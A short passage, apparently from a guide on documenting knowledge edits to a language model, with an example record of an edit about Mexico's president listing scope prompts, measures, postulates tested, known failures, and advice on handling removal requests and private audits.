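
| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | News: Claudia Sheinbaum has been president of Mexico since 1 October 2024, succeeding Andrés Manuel López Obrador |
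| Scope list | 200 in-scope prompts, including consequences; 12,000 out-of-scope prompts, 600 in each of 20 subjects; 15 disputed prompts, scored separately |
| Measure | Scope criterion; then KL divergence on out-of-scope prompts, with the original model first |
| Anchor model | The version before any edits, except on prompts that earlier edits concerned |
| Postulates tested | Success: 198 of 200. Vacuity: no changes on a second run. Extensionality: five rewordings, no more disagreement than between repeated runs. Preservation: 3 of 12,000 answers changed. Consistency and repeated revision: not tested |
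| Known failures | Two replies still refer to the president as "he"; all three changed answers concern Mexican state governors, where the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.3 percent |

For a removal, the record should also state whether the material returned after further training. The published version should leave out whatever the edit was meant to remove. If someone has asked a developer to delete a phone number, the developer can identify the request by a case number in the record and show the test prompts to an auditor in private.
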